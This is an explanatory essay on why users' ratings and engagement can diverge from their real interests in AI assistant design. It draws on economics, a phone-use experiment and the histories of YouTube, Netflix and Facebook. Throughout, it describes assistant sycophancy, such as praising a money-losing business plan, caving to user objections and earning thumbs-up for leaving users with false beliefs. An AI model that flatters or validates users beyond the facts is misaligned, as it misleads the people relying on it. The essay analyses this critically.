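# When what users prefer and what serves them diverge in AI assistant design

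## What are revealed preference and user interest?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that build them track which answers users rate highly, which of two answers they pick, how long they stay and whether they come back. The companies use this information to train the next version and to decide whether to release it. This usually works well, because people tend to like answers that help them. But people sometimes like an answer that leaves them worse off, so a company that follows its users' choices can end up serving them badly.

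Suppose a user has written a business plan for delivering lunches to offices and asks an assistant whether to quit their job for it. The plan leaves out the cost of drivers, and with that cost included, every order loses money. The assistant could give answer A, which praises the plan and encourages the user to go ahead, or answer B, which points out the missing cost and suggests keeping the job until the figures show a profit. The user gets A, gives it a thumbs-up and resigns. Months later, with their savings gone, the user wishes the assistant had given B.

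The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. Nobody can observe this ranking directly, so economists often infer it from choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, with no mention of mental states. Economists have mostly not gone that far, but they still use choices to infer preferences. The simplest rule is that if a person picks X from a set of options that also contains Y, that person ranks X at least as high as Y. For users of an assistant, *revealed preference* is what their choices and behaviour suggest they want, based on their ratings, their picks between answers and their return visits.

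The rule applies only when someone has a set of options to choose from. The user with the business plan never saw answer B, so the thumbs-up shows that they liked A, but not how they would have ranked the two. They might well have picked A anyway. The rating also reflects what the user believed, as well as what they wanted. Presumably they wanted a business that made money, and took the praise as a sign that they had one.

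*Stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked, apart from any particular choice. If a survey had asked this user a week earlier whether an assistant should point out serious mistakes, they would probably have said yes. But people can only rank the priorities that a survey's designers thought to list. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with the answers they rewarded. Length carried more weight in the ratings than any other feature, but the survey had not listed it. Participants did mention length in their own words, and those who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave it less weight when rating.

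*User interest* is what actually makes things go better for the user. Philosophers call much the same idea "well-being", or what is "good for" a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into those based on pleasure, on desires and on a list of objective goods. We don't need to choose among them yet, because giving up a salary for a business that loses money on every order looks bad under all three. The user's later regret is good evidence about their interest, and better than the thumbs-up, since by then they know about the drivers. It is not conclusive, because people can regret a sound decision that turned out badly through bad luck.

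### The signals a company sees

Companies cannot observe a user's interest directly. What reaches them is mostly the following.

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | An immediate verdict from a user who bothered to click | The reason, the answers the user never saw, and what happened next |
| Side-by-side pick | Which of two answers the user liked better on reading them | Whether either was any good, and how the advice turned out |
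| Request to regenerate an answer | That the user wanted another attempt | Whether the first attempt was wrong, unwelcome or just one of several drafts |
| Message count | How much the user wrote | Whether the talk ran long through progress, enjoyment or repeated failure |
| Retention | Whether the user came back within a set period | Which answers brought them back, and whether the visits did any good |
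| Subscription | That someone thought the product worth its price | Which answers earned the money, and whether the payer (an employer, say) is the user |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between side-by-side answers are *approval signals*, meaning immediate judgements of an answer. Message counts, time spent and return visits measure *engagement*, or how much people use a product.

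Thumbs are the most familiar of these. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found a way to give feedback in 32, most commonly a pair of thumbs. The products almost always asked for negative feedback, and asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Thumbs also proved ambiguous when the researchers tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether they were rating the text on the screen or the whole feature. Some participants who were given a more serious problem to report skipped the thumbs at first and looked for another way to report it, especially if they took the thumbs for a simple vote.

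Very few users rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations in Cider Chat, a coding assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's assistant put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand. The ratings therefore come from a small, self-selected group whose tastes may not match everyone else's.

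Behavioural signals are far more plentiful than explicit feedback. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, looked for signs of displeasure in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, against 10,337 cases where the user repeated a question and 4,773 where the user rephrased it. Repeating a question is close to pressing "regenerate", and it is just as hard to interpret. Someone who wrote a flawed business plan and gets answer B might well ask again in the hope of getting A. *UXBench* also warns that even sharing an answer could mean the user was pleased with it or wanted to complain about it. What users write next is more informative, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training models on the content of these follow-up comments helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

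Retention has the advantage of covering every user, including those who never rate a response. Han and colleagues counted users as retained if they were still active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day, and compared retention with the ratings each user gave on that first day. After adjusting for how much people used the assistant that day, they found that a thumbs-up share ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of retention, and a thumbs-down share ten points higher with 7% lower odds. This is a correlation, and people already disposed to like the product may both rate it favorably and return. Still, it suggests that approval and return visits often go together, which makes one a weak check on the other.

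With the business plan, all of these signals could look excellent for months. The user clicks the thumbs-up, comes back every evening to work on menus and suppliers, and perhaps subscribes. The company cannot see the outcome that matters, which is that the business fails. If the user then cancels, nothing connects the cancellation to answer A. A *delayed rating*, which a company collects after the user has acted on an answer or seen its results, could make that connection, but the company has to ask for it.

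### How an assistant is built and released

Developers first *pretrain* a language model on a vast quantity of text, which gives it wide knowledge and fluency but no settled habit of answering questions helpfully. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, written by people or by existing models. Preferences mainly enter at the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more *reward signals* score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In the common method outlined in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), developers collect people's choices between answers, train a *preference model* to predict those choices, and use its predictions as a reward signal. The people choosing are often paid annotators rather than users. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note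 in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that these workers' rankings supply the "human preferences" in training, while a client or project manager often decides which values the rankings should favour. Developers can also train on users' own clicks. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers would earn a heart, and used its score as a reward alongside separate ones for helpfulness and safety. Developers now also train on material generated from written specifications of how an assistant should behave, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback remains central and that most preference datasets capture only what people want in the short term.

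User preferences also affect the decision to launch a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed new versions of ChatGPT at the time. Staff ran test questions and safety checks, and experienced colleagues spent time talking to the model. If it looked promising, the company ran an *A/B test*, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. A thumbs-up on answer A can therefore count twice, first in training, where it makes similar answers more likely, and again at launch, where it supports releasing the model that gives them. For products meant for companionship and entertainment, engagement can be the main test. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on social chatbots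 for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which their developers refined over 15 generations and judged in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the eight new models they deployed raised engagement over the baseline, by as much as 19.4% on a measure of its depth. A seven-day test would end long before the lunch business failed, so its results would not reflect that failure.

### Where preference and interest agree, and where they part

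User feedback is still a good guide in general, because preference and interest usually coincide. OpenAI still says, in its account of a launch that went wrong partly because of how it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. Hong and colleagues had a language model label the cause of displeasure in 1,000 cases of negative feedback, then grouped the labels and had people check them. Wordiness accounted for 34% of the cases and unfinished tasks for 25%. Misread requests, factual errors and unreliable information each accounted for between 10% and 12%, and a mismatch of emotional tone for 2%. Wordiness is partly a matter of taste, but most of the rest are faults that anyone would want a developer to fix. Such a tally cannot include mistakes that users never noticed, such as answer A.

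Sharma and colleagues, a team of four including two members at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, provide the closest real-world evidence to the business-plan case. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. The severe forms were rare, each appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, moderate and severe cases of all three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell well below average where there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's words, or adopted its value judgements, against their own values. Users often expressed regret in those conversations. Where users had adopted a false belief, however, ratings stayed above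 average, presumably because the users did not know it was false.

That pattern is consistent with users giving a thumbs-up and having regrets later, but it doesn't prove that this happened. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Revealed preference and user interest diverge in many ways, but flattery, agreement and prolonged use matter most here. Flattery is praise beyond what the work deserves, as in answer A. Agreement is when the assistant goes along with the user's remark that drivers won't cost much, or gives the right figure and then backs down when the user objects. Both are forms of *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. Prolonged use is a matter of time and habit, and involves no false statement. The user comes back night after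 night to polish the plan, and the company's engagement figures rise whether those evenings improve the business or only delay a talk with an accountant.

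## When is a choice poor evidence of what is good for the chooser?

A company that takes a thumbs-up as a sign of benefit infers first that the user prefers the chosen answer, and then that the preferred answer is better for the user. Economists have argued over both inferences for decades, usually with groceries, pensions or social media as their examples, and much of what they worked out also applies to an AI assistant's answers.

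The step from choice to preference goes back to Samuelson's proposal of 1938. He complained that economists had stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity but had left traces of it in their theory of the consumer. Ten years later he explained how to work out a shopper's ranking from prices and purchases alone. Suppose bread and apples cost $1 each, and a shopper spends $10 on six loaves and four apples. Five of each would also have cost $10, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. Purchases at other prices fill in more of the ranking, as long as the shopper never contradicts it by buying five of each when they could have afforded six loaves and four apples. Samuelson noted that the shopper, whom he called the "guinea-pig", reveals a pattern of preference only if a consistent one exists.

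This method does not address whether bread is good for the shopper. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that from about the middle of 1938 Samuelson favored a theory that kept utility as a ranking of options, contrary to the usual picture that he wanted to rid economics of it. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, point out that economists usually assume the preferences people reveal also represent their true interests. That assumption is more a professional habit than part of the method. Economists readily make it when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but are much more reluctant to make it about pensions.

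### False beliefs, defaults and impatience

Some American workers put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so a worker may choose the shares because he wants safety. His choice reflects both a preference and a false belief. An observer who sees only the choice cannot separate them, and may mistake it for a taste for risk. The thumbs-up for answer A combines a preference and a false belief in the same way.

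People do correct such mistakes when the results come back quickly and hurt. Beshears and colleagues cite evidence that new credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. People learn much less from other people's misfortunes. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing collapsed and wiped out their employees' retirement accounts, workers at other firms barely reduced their holdings of their own employers' shares. Someone who asks an assistant for recipes finds out by dinner whether they work, and after a year their ratings probably deserve some trust. But people may ask whether to quit their job only once in a decade, which gives them little chance to learn from the results.

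The way a choice is presented can also make it poor evidence, even when nobody believes anything false. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for enrolling new employees in the pension plan. Six months after starting work, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if they were enrolled automatically. Employees could join or leave under either rule, but some procrastinate and some take the default as advice from the employer, so neither enrolment rate is a good measure of how many people want a pension. A firm that set no default and required a decision got a rate in between, somewhat closer to the one under automatic enrolment. When an AI assistant gives a user one answer and the user carries on with it, that is likewise poor evidence that the user prefers that answer.

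Impatience can lead even a person who knows everything relevant to choose differently from one day to the next. Economists call this pattern *present bias*. In the standard model, a person multiplies costs and benefits that arrive now by 1, those one period away by β·δ, those two periods away by β·δ², and so on. The factor δ discounts the future at a steady rate. The factor β, when it is below 1, further reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now.

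Take the numbers that Beshears and colleagues use, β = ½ and δ = 1, with a cost of 4 followed one period later by a benefit of 6. Now suppose the cost is the sting of reading answer B and the benefit is a better business plan. When the user thinks about it well in advance, both lie in the future and both shrink by half:

−½(4) + ½(6) = +1

So the user wants honest criticism. When the moment comes, the sting is immediate and only the benefit shrinks:

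−4 + ½(6) = −1

Now the user would rather have praise. Samuelson's method gives two opposite rankings for the same person, and Beshears and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to decide which ranking to follow, so someone has to add an assumption about what matters.

### An experiment with phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured this kind of conflict outside the laboratory. In the spring and summer of 2020, about 2,000 American adults let an app record how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomized two treatments independently. A quarter of the participants were offered a bonus of $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. And 60% got a tool for setting daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and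 most people who hit one could not immediately override it.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. The researchers take this as a sign of habit, in which using less one month makes people want less the next.

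Participants were not paid to limit their phone use, yet 78% of those who could set limits chose ones tight enough to restrict their use and were still using them in the last weeks of the experiment. Among everyone who could set limits, use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This is better evidence of a conflict than survey complaints about phones, because the participants gave up both money and freedom.

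Giving in to temptation today strengthens it tomorrow, so Allcott and colleagues included habit in their model of how much use comes from poor self-control in the long run. They estimated 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes, which come directly from the experiment, because it depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them in setting limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

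People also vary widely around this average. A later paper, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that poor self-control adds less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An hour on Instagram may therefore be something one person wants and another is trying to stop.

Overuse also does not mean that people would be better off without the product. The researchers estimate the loss from poor self-control at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, while estimates of a single platform's value to its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. They suggest sorting features by what people would choose in advance. Some features are so entertaining that people would allow themselves more time, and others make people want to restrict their future use. Both kinds increase the time people spend,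 so a company cannot tell from that time which kind it has built.

### Setting aside suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2007), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a way for economists to discard misleading choices and keep the rest. They describe each choice by the options on offer and the circumstances, such as which option came first, which was the default, or how far ahead the person had to decide. If someone chooses X over Y in all circumstances, X counts as better for them. If their choices conflict, the method doesn't rank the two. But the analyst may look for evidence beyond the choices themselves that the person misunderstood the options in some circumstances, discard the choices made there, and check whether the remaining ones agree.

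This works well for the business plan. The user approved of A while believing that the plan covered its costs. Anyone can check that it didn't, so the thumbs-up doesn't count. If the same user prefers B whenever they can see the cost of drivers, B counts as the better choice.

The method works less well with impatience. Participants in the phone experiment filled in their surveys on Sundays. Suppose one of them sets a limit on Sunday and regrets it on Tuesday night, halfway through a video. One analyst might discard Tuesday's choice because temptation distorted it. Another might discard Sunday's because a survey full of questions about phone addiction would make anyone want to cut back. Allcott and colleagues partly answer the second objection. Participants kept their limits for weeks, and those who showed more demand for restrictions also tended to report more symptoms of addiction. Still,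 neither choice rests on a misunderstanding like the drivers' one, so the method can't rank the two options.

Much depends on who decides which choices are poor evidence. An analyst who discards choices because they turned out badly has already decided what is good for people, so the remaining choices add nothing. A company also profits from some of the answers. It could easily dismiss a thumbs-down as the work of an angry user while keeping every thumbs-up from a delighted one. The obvious precaution is to fix the rule for discarding choices before anyone knows which answer it favors, and to base it on something others can check, such as whether the user had seen the cost of drivers.

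Beshears and colleagues prefer to compare several imperfect sources of evidence. They would estimate people's biases with a formal model, make people choose without a default, give more weight to experienced choosers, look at what a population chooses on average, ask people what they want, and see what well-informed people pick. They would let a government or an employer give people advice they are free to ignore when these sources agree, and would have the government stay out when the sources conflict.

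### Choosing something worse for oneself

Now suppose the user has every figure and as much time as they need. The assistant sets out two versions of the lunch business. One pays its drivers as little as the law allows, and the other pays them decently but halves the user's income. The user picks the second because they think the first is wrong. This choice shows quite accurately what the user prefers, but it doesn't follow that the second version is better *for the user*.

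The economist Amartya Sen accounted for such cases by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post on the essay where he drew the distinction, quotes his example of torture. If knowing that others suffer torture makes you ill, then helping to stop it also helps you, and that is sympathy. If you feel no worse but act to stop it because you think it is wrong, that is commitment. In Sen's words, commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". A user who pays drivers properly acts at least partly from sympathy if she would otherwise lie awake over their pay, and from commitment if she would sleep soundly either way. Sen thought that observing choices could never reveal which motive lay behind them, so economists would also have to ask people, and people would have to examine their own motives.

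The gap between what people choose and what is good for them disappears if a person's interest is defined as whatever they choose. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, finds this definition empty, because under it an egoist, an altruist and a political militant all maximize their own utility, provided that each is consistent. The claim that people choose what is good for them becomes true by definition, so it gives no reason to think that their lives are going well.

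Sen also thought that a single ranking was not enough to describe a person, who may have preferences about their own preferences. The blog post's example is someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more. A user may also enjoy flattery and wish they didn't, but their clicks would show only the enjoyment.

### Products people use but wish did not exist

Even a choice that is well informed and good for the chooser can be poor evidence that a *product* does any good. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers had real consequences. The standard way to value a product is to ask what a person would need in return for giving it up while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, both platforms made students better off. But TikTok's popularity itself makes life worse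 for people who don't use it when all their friends do. When Bursztyn and colleagues also counted this harm to non-users, the value of both platforms turned negative. They call the result a trap, in which active users would prefer that the platform did not exist.

An example with invented figures shows how the same student can give both answers. Suppose the student would want $40 to leave TikTok for a month while their friends stay, but would pay $15 for everyone to leave, themselves included. They would most like everyone to leave, but would rather stay than leave alone. The student is right to stay, since the only alternative they can choose is leaving alone. A company that looks at usage can see that the student prefers staying to leaving alone, but not that they would prefer everyone to leave.

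The experiments covered college students and two platforms whose non-users miss out socially. Asking an assistant about a lunch business is more private, and it isn't obvious that anyone misses out by not doing it. So the result applies to assistants only where something similar happens, for example if people felt they had to use one because everyone around them did. That pressure could also make overuse worse because, as Allcott and colleagues point out, one person's excess use can draw in others, who then form habits of their own.

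### Three theories of interest

All of this assumes some idea of what "better for the user" means, whether that is pleasure, getting what one wants or a list of objective goods. The more plausible desire theories count only informed desires, those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Objective theories count goods such as knowledge, friendship, health and achievement whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The three kinds of theory agree about answer A, but small changes to the story would make them disagree.

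| What happens | Pleasure | Informed desire | Objective goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user believes the praise, resigns and loses their savings | Bad: some happy weeks, then months of worry | Bad: with the facts, the user would not have wanted to resign | Bad: the user loses security and the project fails |
| The user believes the praise, keeps the job and spends happy evenings on a plan they never try | Good | Depends on whether the user, knowing the facts, would still want to be humored | Mixed: enjoyable evenings, but a false view of their own work |
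| The user learns about the drivers and resigns anyway, because they would rather cook and be poor | Bad if the money worries outweigh the joy of cooking | Good | Mixed: worthwhile work, but little security |

The middle case is the awkward one for a company. Nobody loses money, the user is happy, and all the company's metrics look good. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on whether a false belief that never causes trouble can be bad for the person who holds it.

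Informed desire leaves open when to ask people what they want, even if it seems a reasonable compromise. Sen notes that people may judge their future interests differently today than they will later, and he credits the philosopher Derek Parfit with convincing him that this matters. A user who quits their job to cook may be glad of it at thirty and regret it at sixty, despite knowing the same facts both times.

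The choice of theory can change what we conclude from the phone experiment. Participants in the bonus group scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, a modest gain that came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from zero. If interest is pleasure, the experiment gives little reason to think that lower use helped, at least over a few weeks. If interest is getting what one wants on reflection, the case that it helped is much stronger, since people set limits without a reward and gave up money to keep them.

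### The case for trusting choices

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend the traditional approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economics is about what people choose and how institutions such as markets bring those choices together. When economists say a change improves welfare, they mean that people would choose it. Whether it would make people happy is a fair question, but one for therapists rather than economists. Odd behavior doesn't refute this approach. Someone who pays to lock their own apps is choosing which options to have tomorrow, and an economist can model a preference for fewer options as easily as a preference for more. Allcott and colleagues even list Gul and Pesendorfer among the economists whose definition of addiction they follow.

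Defining welfare as what people would choose is a good rule for economists who might otherwise pass off their own tastes as other people's welfare. It is much less useful to a company that wants to know whether its assistant helps, because under that definition a rise in thumbs-up ratings shows only that users chose to give more of them. Sen's objection stands, because Gul and Pesendorfer avoid it by giving up the claim he attacked, that people's choices show what is good for them.

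Robert Sugden, another economist, goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He argues that behavioral economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to work out what that agent would choose. Sugden doubts that this inner agent exists. A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Better reasoning would not reveal which one the customer "really" wants, because the sight of cake made them want it, and wanting cake is not an error of logic. So Sugden would stop looking for true preferences and ask instead whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want.

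Sugden's argument is strong against anyone who claims to know that the Sunday self is the real one and the Tuesday self is not. But it doesn't restore the inference from choice to preference. If the customer has no settled preference between cake and fruit, taking the cake doesn't reveal one, and neither does picking one of two answers when their order on the screen decides the matter. The argument also removes the hope of replacing choice with a hidden, truer preference. It leaves two theories of interest untouched, those based on pleasure and on objective goods, because neither depends on a hidden ranking.

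Bursztyn and colleagues' account of the trap also holds. They asked students about an alternative that the market never offers and took the answers at face value, without overruling anyone's choices.

The hardest objection to escape is that a choice may rest on a false belief. Seeing that the plan leaves out the cost of drivers doesn't require finding a rational agent inside the user. The user thought they were choosing a profitable business, but no such business was on offer. Gul and Pesendorfer could rightly describe this as a sensible choice given what the user believed, but it would still be no evidence that the user is better off. Giving the user the missing figure and letting them choose again would test the objection without requiring a theory of well-being.

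## What did recommender systems show about optimising for engagement?

Technology companies were inferring what people wanted long before they trained AI assistants, using what people clicked, watched and rated. A *recommender system* uses these signals to choose which videos, films or posts to show each user from a collection too large to browse. YouTube, Netflix and Facebook have each publicly explained why they replaced one signal with another, and leaked documents contain some of what Facebook left out.

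### YouTube: from clicks to watch time to surveys

Until 2012, YouTube designed its search results and suggestions to produce views, so a video did well if many people clicked on it. In a 2021 account of its recommendations, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it shows the match, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about it. The fan tries another and gets the same thing. Each misleading video still gets a click, so a system that maximizes clicks will recommend more videos like it.

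In March 2012 YouTube began ranking suggested videos by how long people watched, and in October it extended the change to search. Views fell by 20% at once, and the company accepted the loss. In a post to video makers at the time, YouTube inferred benefit from choice, writing that if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content". It also mentioned that longer viewing would bring in more revenue.

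Watch time solved the tennis fan's problem, because people leave the bedroom video after a few seconds. It did less for people who watch for hours and wish they hadn't. Cristos Goodrow, who wrote the 2021 account, admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language on YouTube. So YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and defined "valued watchtime" as the time they spent on videos they gave four or five. Most people never fill in the survey, so the company trained a model to predict their ratings, and checks it against real answers kept out of its training.

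Surveys miss problems that viewers don't know about. Goodrow notes that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and factual topics, YouTube therefore pays people to judge whether videos are accurate, trains a model on their judgements, and gives the model's output priority over clicks, watch time and surveys.

The company also began demoting sensational, tabloid-style videos in 2015. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. Anyone who had judged the change at that point would have dropped it, but after three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

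### Netflix: from stars to thumbs

Netflix members rated titles thoughtfully but didn't always follow those ratings when choosing what to watch. When Netflix began personalizing its suggestions, it relied entirely on members' one-to-five-star ratings of films and shows. In March 2017, Variety reported from a press briefing that members would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch the silly films more often. Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice-president of product, said the company had made ratings less important because behavior was the more important signal.

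That year Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* attributes the change to people's confusion about the stars, a different reason from Yellin's. Stars on shopping and review sites show the average of everyone's ratings, whereas Netflix members were supposed to use them to teach the system their own tastes. In tests, the thumbs brought in three times as many ratings. Netflix also replaced the stars beside each title with a predicted percentage match.

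Three times as many ratings doesn't show that members liked what they watched any better, and the announcement gives no figures on that. The documentaries also have more than one possible explanation. Members may have wanted to be people who watch documentaries but given in to something easier in the evening. Or they may have used five stars to mean "this is an excellent film" and three to mean "this is what I like after work", in which case choosing the three-star film wasn't giving in. One reader commented under the Variety article that they would leave fluff on repeat in the background but watch something good only once, with full attention, so counting viewings would favor the fluff.

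### Facebook: from viewing time to "meaningful" interaction

In January 2018, Facebook changed its News Feed to try to move away from passive viewing. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, described the aim as connecting with people instead of consuming media in isolation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that posts from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being than posts from friends and family. Facebook also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and shares had been falling throughout 2017, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents.

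Facebook's new ranking aimed at "meaningful social interactions" and gave a post more credit for comments and emotional emojis than for likes. Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reported that the changes had cut time spent on the site by roughly 5%. Zuckerberg defended the drop as good for the business in the long run.

But people also comment when they are angry. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes an email that Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, sent to Facebook in the fall of 2018. A BuzzFeed post about things that white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's posts on animals and self-care had trouble getting noticed. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political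 parties were rewriting their posts to provoke outrage, because outrage now spread. Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Facebook's user tests had shown little sign of harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 test in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. These tests compared two groups of readers, but the damage came through the publishers. Both groups were reading angrier posts once BuzzFeed and the political parties had changed what they wrote. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and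 shares to promote political posts.

### A model of two selves

The YouTube and Netflix cases both raise the possibility that people keep watching things they don't much want to watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this mathematically. It compares the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl out of kindness, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

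In the model, a user looks at items one at a time. After each one, the user's impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, in which case the user continues without thinking. Otherwise, the user's reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item for as long as it remains interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability *q*, the "span" of the content. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

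A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user views 1/(1−*q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. That takes another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, and each of them costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding up the two phases gives the expected number of items viewed, *T*, and the expected benefit, *S*:

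T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self can foresee all this, so if *S* is negative the user doesn't visit at all.

The company sees *T* but not *S*. In the following example *W* is 1, and the company tries three changes to its original feed.

| Feed | p | q | v | Items viewed (T) | Benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
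| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.875 | 3 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 16 − 1 = 15 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1.5 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 4 − 1 = 3 |

Each change raises viewing by half. The moreish feed keeps people viewing after they have had enough, and their benefit falls from 9 to 6. The feed that stays interesting for longer raises their benefit to 15. The padded feed spreads less value over more items, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, and their benefit falls to 3. The company can't distinguish these results by the number of items viewed.

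Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways the gap can arise. If the content that maximizes viewing is worse for users than some other content the company could have shown, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value per item. Viewing depends only on *p* and *q*, so if the content isn't more moreish, the extra viewing must come from a longer span. A longer span would normally make the user better off, so if the user is worse off, each item must be worth less.

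More moreish content can still serve users better if it is also more enjoyable. If *p* rises to 0.8 and *v* rises from 3 to 4, the user's benefit goes up from 9 to 11. But raising only *p* in the original feed eventually harms the user. At 0.9, the user views 14 items and gets a benefit of only 1. Slightly above that, the benefit turns negative and the user quits. The company would see viewing climb steadily until the user's benefit reached zero, and then collapse.

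Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways for a company to find out which kind of feed it has. If visits get longer but fewer people visit, the content is probably moreish. The company can also insert a suggested break. People who are still interested will carry on after it, while those who were staying only on impulse will tend to leave.

The company in this model aims only to benefit its users and makes no money from extra viewing. It still fails them because it uses viewing as a measure of benefit. This result is useful because complaints about social media usually start with greed, and it shows that a company can fail its users without being greedy. The result depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which Kleinberg and colleagues assume and Sugden would dispute. Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment at least suggests that the conflict itself is real.

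### What it costs to steer the system

Users who notice that a recommender system has misjudged what they want can try to correct it by refusing what it offers. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start on an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. The system infers the user's type from what they refuse.

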